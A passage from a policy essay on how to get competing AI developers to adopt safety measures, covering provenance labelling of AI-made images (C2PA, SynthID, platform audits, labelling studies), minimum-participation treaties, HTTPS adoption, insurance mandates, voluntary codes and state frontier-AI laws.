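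METR's reviews make self-reporting less of a problem than it was in February. Its reviewers saw private data, publicly disagreed with Anthropic and disclosed that the company had redacted important evidence. But Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

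The promise to match rivals' better safeguards is the weakest of the replies. It commits Anthropic only to a significant effort, not necessarily to any delay, and covers only safeguards that would burden Anthropic no more than the competitor. The promise will help good safeguards spread when they are easy to adopt. When a safeguard would burden both firms heavily, Anthropic could still say that it had tried and go ahead with its release.

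### Safeguards that help even if only one firm adopts them

The effect of a careless rival depends on whether attackers can switch to its model. Suppose three developers' AI systems each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe through their own faults, independently of one another, and a safeguard cuts each system's chance to 1%. Suppose also that an attacker always picks the least guarded of the three, and succeeds 10% of the time with an unguarded model and 1% of the time with a guarded one.

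| Developers with the safeguard | Chance of a catastrophe from the systems' own faults | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 10% |
| One | 20% | 10% |
| Two | 12% | 10% |
| All three | 3% | 1% |

One careful developer reduces the first risk by about a quarter, even though a single failure anywhere is enough for a catastrophe. The attacker's chances of success fall only once every developer is careful.

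The attacker's column assumes that all three models are equally capable. If only one developer has a model good enough for the attack, its safeguard does the whole job until somebody else catches up. Real safeguards fall at various points between the two columns:

| Safeguard | Effect if one developer adopts it and its rivals don't |
|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring its own AI systems for sabotage | Reduces that developer's share of the risk |
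| Publishing safety methods and risk reports | Helps rivals, regulators and the public, who can use them without joining anything |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Works until an attacker finds an equally capable model without the block |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Works while the developer's model is better than any that a thief could steal or download elsewhere |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Delays the danger by as long as rivals need to catch up |

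The two lists in Anthropic's policy don't follow this division closely. The list of things the company will do regardless of its rivals includes blocking help with biological weapons, although an attacker can turn to another company's AI. The recommendations for the whole industry include a standard under which even a malicious employee with full access, up to the chief executive, could not use the company's AI to cause a catastrophe. That protection would be just as useful against Anthropic's own staff if rivals were careless. The burden each measure places on Anthropic seems to explain the lists better. The company found the first safeguard manageable, while the second could slow its research and put it at a disadvantage.

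The cost of some safeguards depends on who else takes part. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their model weights against the strongest likely thieves who are outside any credible safety agreement. A company or government that joined such an agreement would no longer count as a threat to the other members' weights. Security that is too expensive for one developer alone could therefore become affordable once the most dangerous potential thieves have joined.

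## Labelling AI-made content when only some take part

Telling the public which pictures are AI-made takes cooperation, unlike testing a model for sabotage, which its developer can do alone. Other companies have to pass the information on, and viewers have to notice it. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, posted 105 AI-made images on Instagram and reported in March 2026 that Instagram had labelled only 15 of them. Instagram's owner, Meta, had promised two years earlier to help people recognise such images.

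### Two kinds of provenance mark

Labelling is a chain measure that runs from the generator that writes a provenance mark, through editing tools and platforms, to the viewer who reads the label. The main industry standard for these marks is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Wersényi and Koech (2026) describe in *Content Credentials* how the coalition formed in 2021, when Adobe merged its own project with one run by Microsoft and the BBC. A C2PA mark is signed metadata, which means information stored in the file next to the picture itself. It works as follows:

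1. The program that makes or edits the picture records facts about it, such as that an AI model generated it.
2. The program computes a hash of the file, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the picture.
3. It bundles the facts with the hash and signs the bundle with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which a certificate links to the signer.
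4. The signed bundle, called a manifest, travels with the file. Each later program can add its own manifest, which builds up a history.

If someone alters the picture, the hash no longer matches, and if someone alters the recorded facts, the signature check fails. But anyone can delete the whole manifest, which leaves an ordinary-looking picture with no recorded history. Manifests are often lost without any intent to deceive. Social media platforms commonly strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. Taking a screenshot, resizing the picture or changing its file format can also remove or break the manifest, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

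Google DeepMind's SynthID watermarks an image by adding a pattern to its pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. The watermark is more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot, but it carries less information. OpenAI now adds both to its images so that the watermark remains if the metadata is lost.

The absence of both marks does not prove that a picture is real. When OpenAI's public checking tool finds no mark, it reports no conclusion, because someone may have removed one.

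### Generators

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image generators before any EU law required marking. They made at least two pictures with each, one of them an obvious deepfake (usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's), and looked for hidden marks and visible labels.

| Type of generator | Number tested | Wrote a hidden mark | Showed a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers' own products, such as ChatGPT and Gemini | 10 | 8 | 2 |
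| Apps built on another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models that anyone can try on the Hugging Face website | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apps that don't name the model they use | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

Both totals include generators whose marking was partial or removable. Five of the 19 generators marked only some of their pictures, so 14 (28%) marked them consistently. Of the nine with a visible label, five let users remove it by changing a setting or paying for a subscription, which leaves four (8%), the figure in the paper's abstract. Twelve of the 19 used metadata, which is easy to remove.

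The 38% is a share of generators, not of pictures. Large developers' products were much more likely to add a mark, and those products presumably make far more pictures than a small phone app does, so the share of AI-made pictures that were marked when made was probably higher than 38%.

Rijsbosch and colleagues say companies hold back from marking AI-made pictures because many customers want pictures with no sign of AI in them, and some apps charge for removing the label. Large developers have a reason to mark pictures, since AI models get worse when they train on AI-made material, but apps that only rent or download a model don't have that reason. Most of the apps that named their model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies provide for a watermark in some of their models, but it was missing from the pictures that many of these apps produced.

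### Platforms

Indicator first audited the platforms in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

The second audit, in March 2026, used generators from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, compared the results with the kinds of mark each platform reads:

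| Platform | Share labelled | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% | Some of Meta's |

Much of the failure came from incompatible formats. Meta recorded the AI origin in ordinary photo metadata, OpenAI in a simple C2PA manifest and Google in a more complex one. LinkedIn read C2PA but not ordinary photo metadata, and Instagram did the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's version. A platform can read a mark only if it supports the format the generator used. Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, yet its generator did not appear to write C2PA marks.

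The IPTC recommends that every generator write the AI origin in both formats. This would be an easy fix, since LinkedIn could then recognise Meta's pictures without changing anything, and Instagram could recognise Google's and OpenAI's. It wouldn't solve every problem, because Instagram missed some of Meta's own pictures, and Indicator found that results also depended on which device it used to upload a file.

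C2PA marks are much rarer in published images generally. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on 6,845 images the organisation had collected from websites, largely news sites, by July 2026. Only 15 (0.22%) had a C2PA manifest, and four of those were the IPTC's own. One of the 15 no longer matched its hash, probably because a web server had compressed the image after it was signed.

This figure shows that a missing mark is almost no evidence of whether a picture is real. It doesn't measure how many marks survive publication, because most of the images were presumably ordinary photographs that never had a mark.

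### What reaches the viewer

People may see a label and still not take in what it means. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI-made image. Some of the pictures carried a credit or a label. Participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought even the real photograph was AI-made. Labels did little to correct these mistakes.

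The next table multiplies the measured rates. It assumes that half of viewers notice and understand a label, which is a guess, and that nobody edits or screenshots the picture first.

| Picture | Generator marks it | Platform labels it | Viewer takes it in | Viewers informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a random one of the 50 generators, on Instagram | 38% | 14% | 50% | 3% |
| The same, averaged over the five platforms | 38% | 46% | 50% | 9% |
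| The same, on LinkedIn | 38% | 67% | 50% | 13% |
| From OpenAI, on LinkedIn | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| From a forger who picks a generator without marks | 0% | – | – | 0% |

The figures in the first three rows are somewhat too low, because the audits' failure rates already include pictures that a generator had marked badly, and because the 38% is from 2025. The differences between the rows are more informative than any single row. Where a generator and a platform work together, the main limit is whether viewers notice the label, but labels never reach the people a careful forger wants to fool.

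Labels may also fail to change viewers' minds. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were as persuasive with an AI label as without one. This is less of a problem for pictures, where the question is usually whether an event took place. An AI-made photograph of a riot is not evidence that the riot happened, whereas an argument can be sound even if AI wrote it.

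### Do people trust unlabelled fakes more?

A tracing app that misses a contact leaves that person no worse off than before, unless they take the lack of an alert to mean they are safe. Labels carry the same risk, because people who get used to seeing them on AI-made pictures may assume that a picture without one is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for it in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and rated whether the event shown had really happened, on a scale the researchers converted to 0 to 1. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

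Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (range 0.006 to 0.031). Much of that rise may have been justified, because belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs but by only 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

If belief falls by 0.09 for each labelled fake and rises by 0.011 for each unlabelled one, labels reduce average belief in fakes only if they appear on more than roughly 11% of them. If belief in unlabelled fakes rises by the full 0.019, the threshold is about 17%. Based on the table above, Instagram labels about 5% of pictures from a random generator (38% × 14%), which is below both thresholds.

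Labelling on Instagram may still do more good than harm. A quarter of the posts in the experiment had a label, and people who rarely see labels probably infer less from a missing one. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of greater trust in real photographs.

Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had 11,044 participants in two experiments, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change for unlabelled AI images, because two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing labels made people more inclined to think that these images were authentic, but also more suspicious of images in general. This may explain why the results differ, since which effect is stronger could well depend on the images and on how often labels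 appear.

There is more consistent evidence that labels can have a different side effect, reducing belief in true statements. In the experiments with 11,044 people, readers were less likely to believe and share a post when its AI-made illustration was labelled, even if the post's claim was true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) found the same in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, and also found that false claims became more believable when they came with a human-made picture. Readers seem to treat the label as a judgement of the claim, although it only describes how the picture was made.

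Better wording might help. According to the research review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels that warn of harm do more to discourage people from sharing misinformation than labels that only state that AI was involved. Marking real content might also help. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which labelling some news headlines "Verified" removed the extra trust in unlabelled ones. For photographs, cameras and news organisations would have to sign their pictures, and so far very few published images show evidence of a signature.

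### Leaving disclosure to users

If no mark survives, the platform depends on the person who posts the content to disclose that it is AI-made. Few do so when they have something to lose. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos that campaigns made at least partly with AI for that year's American elections. More than 70% of them carried no disclosure. The true undisclosed share is probably higher, since researchers can more easily find AI-made videos that are labelled.

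Scientists disclose their use of AI even less. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found that about 70% of the journals they studied had a policy on AI, usually one that required authors to disclose its use. They searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (0.1%) disclosed using AI. Many of the papers may have been written without AI, but even if only one in ten had used it, about 1% of those would have disclosed it.

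Disclosing AI use and reporting a positive test both mostly help strangers, but disclosing AI use can do more harm to the person who does it. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, participants who believed that a picture was AI-made rated the news outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower and were about 10 percentage points less likely to want its newsletter. An honest campaign or newspaper would lose trust that a rival could keep by staying quiet. Marks that the software adds automatically are more promising, because they don't require anyone to volunteer for that loss.

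### Google and OpenAI adopt the same marks

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that its images would carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as C2PA metadata. Google already used both. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* described the agreement between two large companies as possible progress towards an industry-wide standard. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July and began letting other companies build its checking tool into their products.

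On the same day, Google said that it would bring its SynthID check to Google Search and the Chrome browser and add a check for C2PA marks, according to Jetstream. This could let people check content without relying on the platform where they found it. For example, somebody who sees a suspicious picture on Instagram could check its watermark in the browser even if Instagram shows no label and has stripped the metadata.

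Checking tools only help viewers who are suspicious enough to use them, so they are likely to be more useful to journalists and fact-checkers than to someone scrolling through a feed. A label informs everyone who notices it, including the people a fake is most likely to fool, those who would never have doubted the picture.

Coordination between two companies also leaves out everybody else. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that OpenAI's measures apply only to its own products. Indicator did both of its audits before the announcement, so they can't show whether platforms labelled more content because of it.

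### What the law now requires

California and the European Union have since made parts of the chain compulsory. These were the main duties as of 5 December 2026:

| Place | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Generators launched since 2 August 2026 must mark their output in a machine-readable way | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU | Older generators must do the same | In force since 2 December 2026 |
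| EU | Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| California | Generators must write a hidden mark and offer a free tool to check for it | In force since 2 August 2026 for large generators and 30 September for the rest |
| California | Large platforms must detect marks and show users what they contain | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California | Websites that host AI models must not knowingly offer generators that write no mark | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
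| California | Makers of cameras and phones have duties of their own | Starts on 1 January 2028 |

A late amendment gave older generators in the EU the extra four months, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines for breaking the EU's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. In California, the penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

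California rewrote its law on 30 September, less than two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new version covers every publicly available generator, while the old one covered only those with more than a million monthly users. The new version also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. Until the platforms' duties begin in January, the act therefore requires marks but does not ensure that anyone sees them.

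These laws have already changed what some companies do. In August 2026, Adobe began attaching C2PA metadata automatically to content that people make or edit with its AI tools. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* tells customers they cannot turn this off, because new laws require it. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October, also to comply with the law.

California's requirements for platforms could make a larger difference. They apply to social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users, according to the text of the law on CalMatters (2026). If the rules led 95% of generators to mark their pictures and platforms to label 95% of marked pictures, and half of viewers still took in the label, the share informed would rise from 9% to 45%. The EU's marking rules apply to the companies that provide AI systems,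 not to the platforms where people share the results.

Enforcement will be hardest against the kinds of generators that marked their output least often. Of the 40 generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues chose from search results and app stores, only three came from a company based in the EU. A regulator can easily find OpenAI or Adobe, but a phone app with an obscure owner abroad can disappear and return under another name.

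In 2025, only two of the ten generators on Hugging Face marked their output, and people can download many such models and run them on their own computers. From January, California bars websites that host models from knowingly offering a generator that doesn't mark its output. But people who have already downloaded one can keep using it and share copies.

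## Ways to get competing firms to join

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, partly because staying out was expensive. Few voluntary AI safety measures put similar pressure on those who refuse. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them.

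### Promises that bind only once enough others sign

A minimum participation rule makes a promise binding only when a stated number or share of parties has joined. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) tested such rules with a simple game. Four players have 20 points each. Every point a player puts into a common pot gives 0.4 points to each of the four, including the giver. The table shows the payoffs when some players put in everything and the rest put in nothing.

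| Players who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

Contributing leaves a player 12 points worse off than holding back, whatever the others do. If everyone else contributes, for example, a player gets 32 points by contributing and 44 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and selfish players get 20 points each when they could have had 32 by all contributing.

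Now suppose nobody's promise binds until all four have signed. If the other three have signed, a player gets 32 by signing and 20 by refusing, because a refusal cancels the deal. Signing first is also safe, since a player whose promise never takes effect keeps the 20. The rule removes the reason to free ride, provided somebody enforces the promises.

If three signatures are enough, the deal can go ahead without the fourth player, who then gets 44 while the others get 24, so every player would prefer to be the one who doesn't sign. But one stubborn player can no longer stop the deal, so it's unclear from theory alone which rule is better.

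Gerber and colleagues had 196 students in Hamburg play ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with a computer enforcing every promise:

| Rule | Rounds in which a deal took effect | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All four must sign | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three are enough | 44% | 9.3 |
| Try for all four, then accept three | 53% | 12.4 |

The weaker rule didn't produce more deals, and four-fifths of its deals left one player out. The gap between 57% and 44% could be due to chance, but the gap in contributions is too large for that. Allowing a second attempt with three players didn't help either. Groups that had just failed to get four signatures were less likely to reach a deal than groups that needed only three from the start, perhaps because players took the failure as a sign that somebody meant to free ride.

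Even when signing carried no risk, 43% of rounds ended without a deal. If players decided independently, each must have signed about 87% of the time. At that rate, ten parties would all sign 25% of the time, and 44 parties would all sign about once in 500 attempts.

Resentment of free riders can also block a deal. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), groups of six voted on the minimum number of members their deal needed. When every contribution was useful, the groups usually required all six members, and most of their deals succeeded. In other groups only the first three contributions were useful, so the best deal left three players out. When all players had the same payoffs, each member of that deal got 13.5 points and each outsider got 23.5, while everyone got 10 if there was no deal.

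Groups that chose the three-member minimum reached a three-member deal only about half the time. Players could see one another's decisions, so the last to decide knew that refusing would prevent the deal. Some apparently gave up 3.5 points to stop others from gaining 13.5 without contributing. A company's board may decide less emotionally than a student, but executives who complain about careless rivals could also reject a pact that leaves those rivals out.

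### The ozone treaty and the nuclear test ban

The Montreal Protocol set moderate conditions for taking effect. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, at least 11 parties had to ratify it, representing at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives 1986 figures for 20 large consumers. The United States accounted for 32% of their total and the European Community for 30%, so neither could block the treaty alone. China and India together accounted for only about 4%, so the treaty could start without them. It took effect in 1989.

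Countries that stayed out then faced trade limits. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the chemicals from outsiders within a year, and later to list products containing them that they would also refuse. Members also had to consider banning goods from outsiders that were made with the chemicals but did not contain them. A country could be exempted without joining if it showed that it was meeting the treaty's targets.

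South Korea could probably have made all the ozone-destroying chemicals it needed, and early estimates put the cost of replacing them far above the aid it could expect. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets, so it joined in 1992.

The trade limits created a tipping point, because each new member closed another market to non-members. But the limits were not enough by themselves. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, when members agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for substitutes. India and China had said they would join only with such help. The OECD concludes that the fund was critical to bringing them in, and that the trade limits then made joining the best choice for nearly everyone else. It acknowledges that nobody can separate the effects of the fund, the trade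 limits and other influences, such as growing public concern.

By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Many didn't yet have to cut their use of the chemicals it controlled, since developing countries had ten extra years. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main chemicals fell by 88% in the European Union but rose by 95% in China.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, set a much harder condition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, it takes effect only after 44 named countries that had nuclear power or research reactors have all ratified it. A conference declaration on the website of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan lists 178 ratifications, but only 35 from those 44 countries, so the treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

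The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia, the ninth missing country, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia justified the withdrawal by pointing to the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. When an agreement requires everyone to join, each refusal gives the others an excuse to stay out.

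It made sense to require all 44 states to ratify the test ban treaty, because one holdout can undermine a ban. India, for example, has little reason to give up testing if Pakistan can continue. But the treaty imposed no trade limits on holdouts. Even without taking effect, it has had some benefits, including a working network for detecting nuclear explosions. The UN's disarmament chief warned in 2026 that new tests would erode restraint, which implies that some restraint exists.

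An AI agreement modelled on the ozone treaty might bind its members once developers with two-thirds of the computing power for advanced models had signed. No single firm could block it unless it controlled more than a third of that power. This threshold would work better for a promise to test models than for a promise to hold back a dangerous capability, because any capable firm in the remaining third could release that capability. Requiring every leading developer to sign would close that gap but give each of them a veto.

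Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. These work somewhat like a minimum participation rule in a treaty, except that Anthropic itself judges whether its rivals have done enough, while a neutral official counts a treaty's ratifications. A pact between developers would also need a neutral body to decide when enough of them had joined and whether they were keeping their promises.

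*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes using threshold pledges to decide whether an AI agent should keep running. People affected by the agent would pledge money for or against it, and it would receive computing power only if net support passed a set level. To limit the influence of wealth, the scheme adds the square roots of the pledges on each side and squares the sum. Five supporters who pledge 4 each count for 100, while one opponent who pledges 36 counts for 36. The proposal is theoretical, and it excludes agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, to which a fixed safety limit would apply regardless of support.

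### How encrypted web connections spread

The share of web pages loaded over HTTPS, an encrypted connection, rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to 81% in early 2020. No general law required websites to switch. They switched because encryption became cheaper and because the companies that control how people reach websites pressured them.

HTTPS stops others on the network from reading or altering data sent between a browser and a website. The site needs a certificate, a digital file that proves it controls its web address. Certificates used to cost money, and owners often had to install and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues them free, and software can install and renew them.

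Browser makers pressured websites to adopt encryption by warning users about sites that hadn't. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018, it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. Google had also given encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search results since 2014.

Let's Encrypt reported that 58% of page loads used HTTPS in June 2017 and 81% did in February 2020. Much of the growth therefore came before the general warning, although Google had announced its plans well in advance. The free certificates, the warnings and the search advantage overlapped, so these totals can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

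Encryption was an easy case for this approach because each site that adopted it protected its own visitors, whatever other sites did, and a browser could check for it instantly. Three or four browser makers controlled websites' access to almost all their visitors, much as Singapore's shopping malls controlled residents' access to shops when they required TraceTogether. But a certificate only shows that a connection is private, not that the site is honest, and fraudsters can get free certificates too.

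For AI, free testing software could serve the same purpose as free certificates. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered a testing toolkit called Inspect since 2024. App stores, cloud providers and websites that host models could then act as gatekeepers by refusing models without published test results. But software can't instantly verify that a model is safe, so a gatekeeper might check only that a report exists. Some gatekeepers also have mixed motives, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power while developing their own AI models.

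The approach is better suited to safeguards that are well understood and that software can check for. Bengio and colleagues say that the methods for preventing AI-made child abuse images are comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption. Provenance marks are also good candidates, since a browser can look for them automatically.

### Buyers, insurers and journals

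A large customer can make a safeguard a condition of doing business. Since October 2014, the British government has required suppliers to hold a basic cybersecurity certificate, Cyber Essentials, for certain contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. A supplier that refuses loses the contract, even if few of its competitors have the certificate. The requirement has little effect on firms that don't sell to the government. In an official survey ten years later, only about 3% of British businesses said they followed the scheme.

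Governments could similarly buy AI systems only from developers that publish a safety framework and allow outside testing. The few companies that build the most advanced models could gain a lot from government contracts, so a purchasing rule might influence them more easily than small businesses. It would not influence a developer that gives its model away or sells mainly abroad.

Insurers could use their prices to press developers to adopt safeguards. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would halve the risk, which is worth $5 billion a year to society. But the owners can't lose more than the $50 billion, so the safeguard is worth only $250 million a year to them, and they won't buy it.

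If the law required the developer to carry $200 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be $2 billion a year, and an insurer that recognised the safeguard could halve that premium. The owners would then gain $1.25 billion a year from a safeguard costing $1 billion. This works only if the insurer can judge the risk and the required cover is large enough. With $100 billion of cover, the owners would gain only $750 million and would still refuse to adopt the safeguard.

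Insurance can also make firms less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' monitoring and price incentives outweigh this effect. Some insurers have inspected their customers and spread safer practices, while others have charged too little to win business or encouraged customers to comply only superficially. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance is most likely to make firms more careful overall when the risk is catastrophic, because competition and ordinary lawsuits do least to keep firms careful about such risks.

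Trout proposes a narrow legal mandate requiring the few largest developers to insure against only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The mandate would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its members, which would have no competitor to undercut. Trout would bar developers from using an insurer that they own alone, because it could charge its parent company whatever it liked. The market is unlikely to produce this arrangement without government action, and no insurer has a record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from.

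In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not entered in a public register. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials in the main American register rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. Researchers needed those journals for their careers, and the condition applied equally to everyone who wanted to publish in them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes something similar for claims about AI safety. Under its code of conduct, researchers would share their evidence, report uncertainty and submit important claims to independent checks. A laboratory that followed the code alone would pay for these checks and move more slowly than its competitors. Navaie therefore suggests that journals and conferences make the requirements part of their review, with random audits and a lottery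 to choose which claims outsiders must verify.

In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its main claim. Only one person assessed the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share citing such verification could be as high as 28%. A journal's requirement for verification would work best on academics and on companies that want scientific recognition, because a developer can publish a safety report on its own website without a journal's approval.

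### Public codes and the value of signing

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting the AI Act's mandatory duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, shortly before those duties began to apply. The Commission also promised signers less paperwork and more legal certainty. A developer that refuses to sign must prove its compliance some other way and may face more questions.

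By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others were small firms that don't build advanced models, so the total is a poor measure of the code's reach. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, who agree to assess severe risks, keep a safety framework and report serious incidents.

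Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signers.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which followed on 9 November 2026, is not backed by any such law. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

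| | EU code of practice | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 26 companies by early August 2025, plus xAI for one chapter | Six countries and ten companies |
| Leading AI developers that signed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others |
| Notable absences | Meta, major Chinese developers | The United States, China, Google, Meta |
| What a signer gains | An accepted way to show it is obeying the law | Goodwill, and alerts from other signers |
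| What a refuser faces | The same law, with more to prove | Possible criticism |

Google signed the code, which offered a legal benefit, but not the call, which offered none. This fits the idea that firms respond to what they gain by signing, but the documents differ in other ways too, and one company's choices are weak evidence. Missing firms matter more for the call than for the code because an alert helps only if one firm sends it and another acts on it. Google and Meta have not promised to do either under the call.

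Meta refused to sign the EU code but still had the same basic legal duties as everybody else. Fines for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models can be as large as those for breaking the EU's labelling rules. A code like this mainly makes it easier to comply, while the law behind it keeps a firm from gaining much by staying out.

### Turning voluntary practice into law

Three American states have taken this further by making parts of developers' own safety practice compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties for large developers of advanced models:

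| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year |

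New York has already opened registration for the developers its law covers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A careful developer that publishes a framework or reports an accident is no longer at a disadvantage, because its large competitors must do the same. California also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to explain important changes. This closes a gap in the White House commitments, which nobody enforced.

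The developer still decides most of what its framework promises. It can promise little, or include an exception that lets it relax its safeguards if rivals are careless, and still comply with the law by following its framework. Illinois's audits should make it harder for developers to claim safeguards that don't exist, but an auditor may still find that a company has fully complied with a weak framework.

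The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's can reach $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A developer could gain far more by releasing a model ahead of a rival. The laws probably put more pressure on companies by exposing them to scrutiny from customers, investors and courts than by fining them.

### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

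Competition law makes it risky for firms to solve the problem among themselves. American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among leading developers to delay their models would give customers less choice. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

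Authorities also have reason to suspect that competitors will agree to do less. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. Firms that privately set an AI safety standard could likewise end up agreeing not to exceed it.

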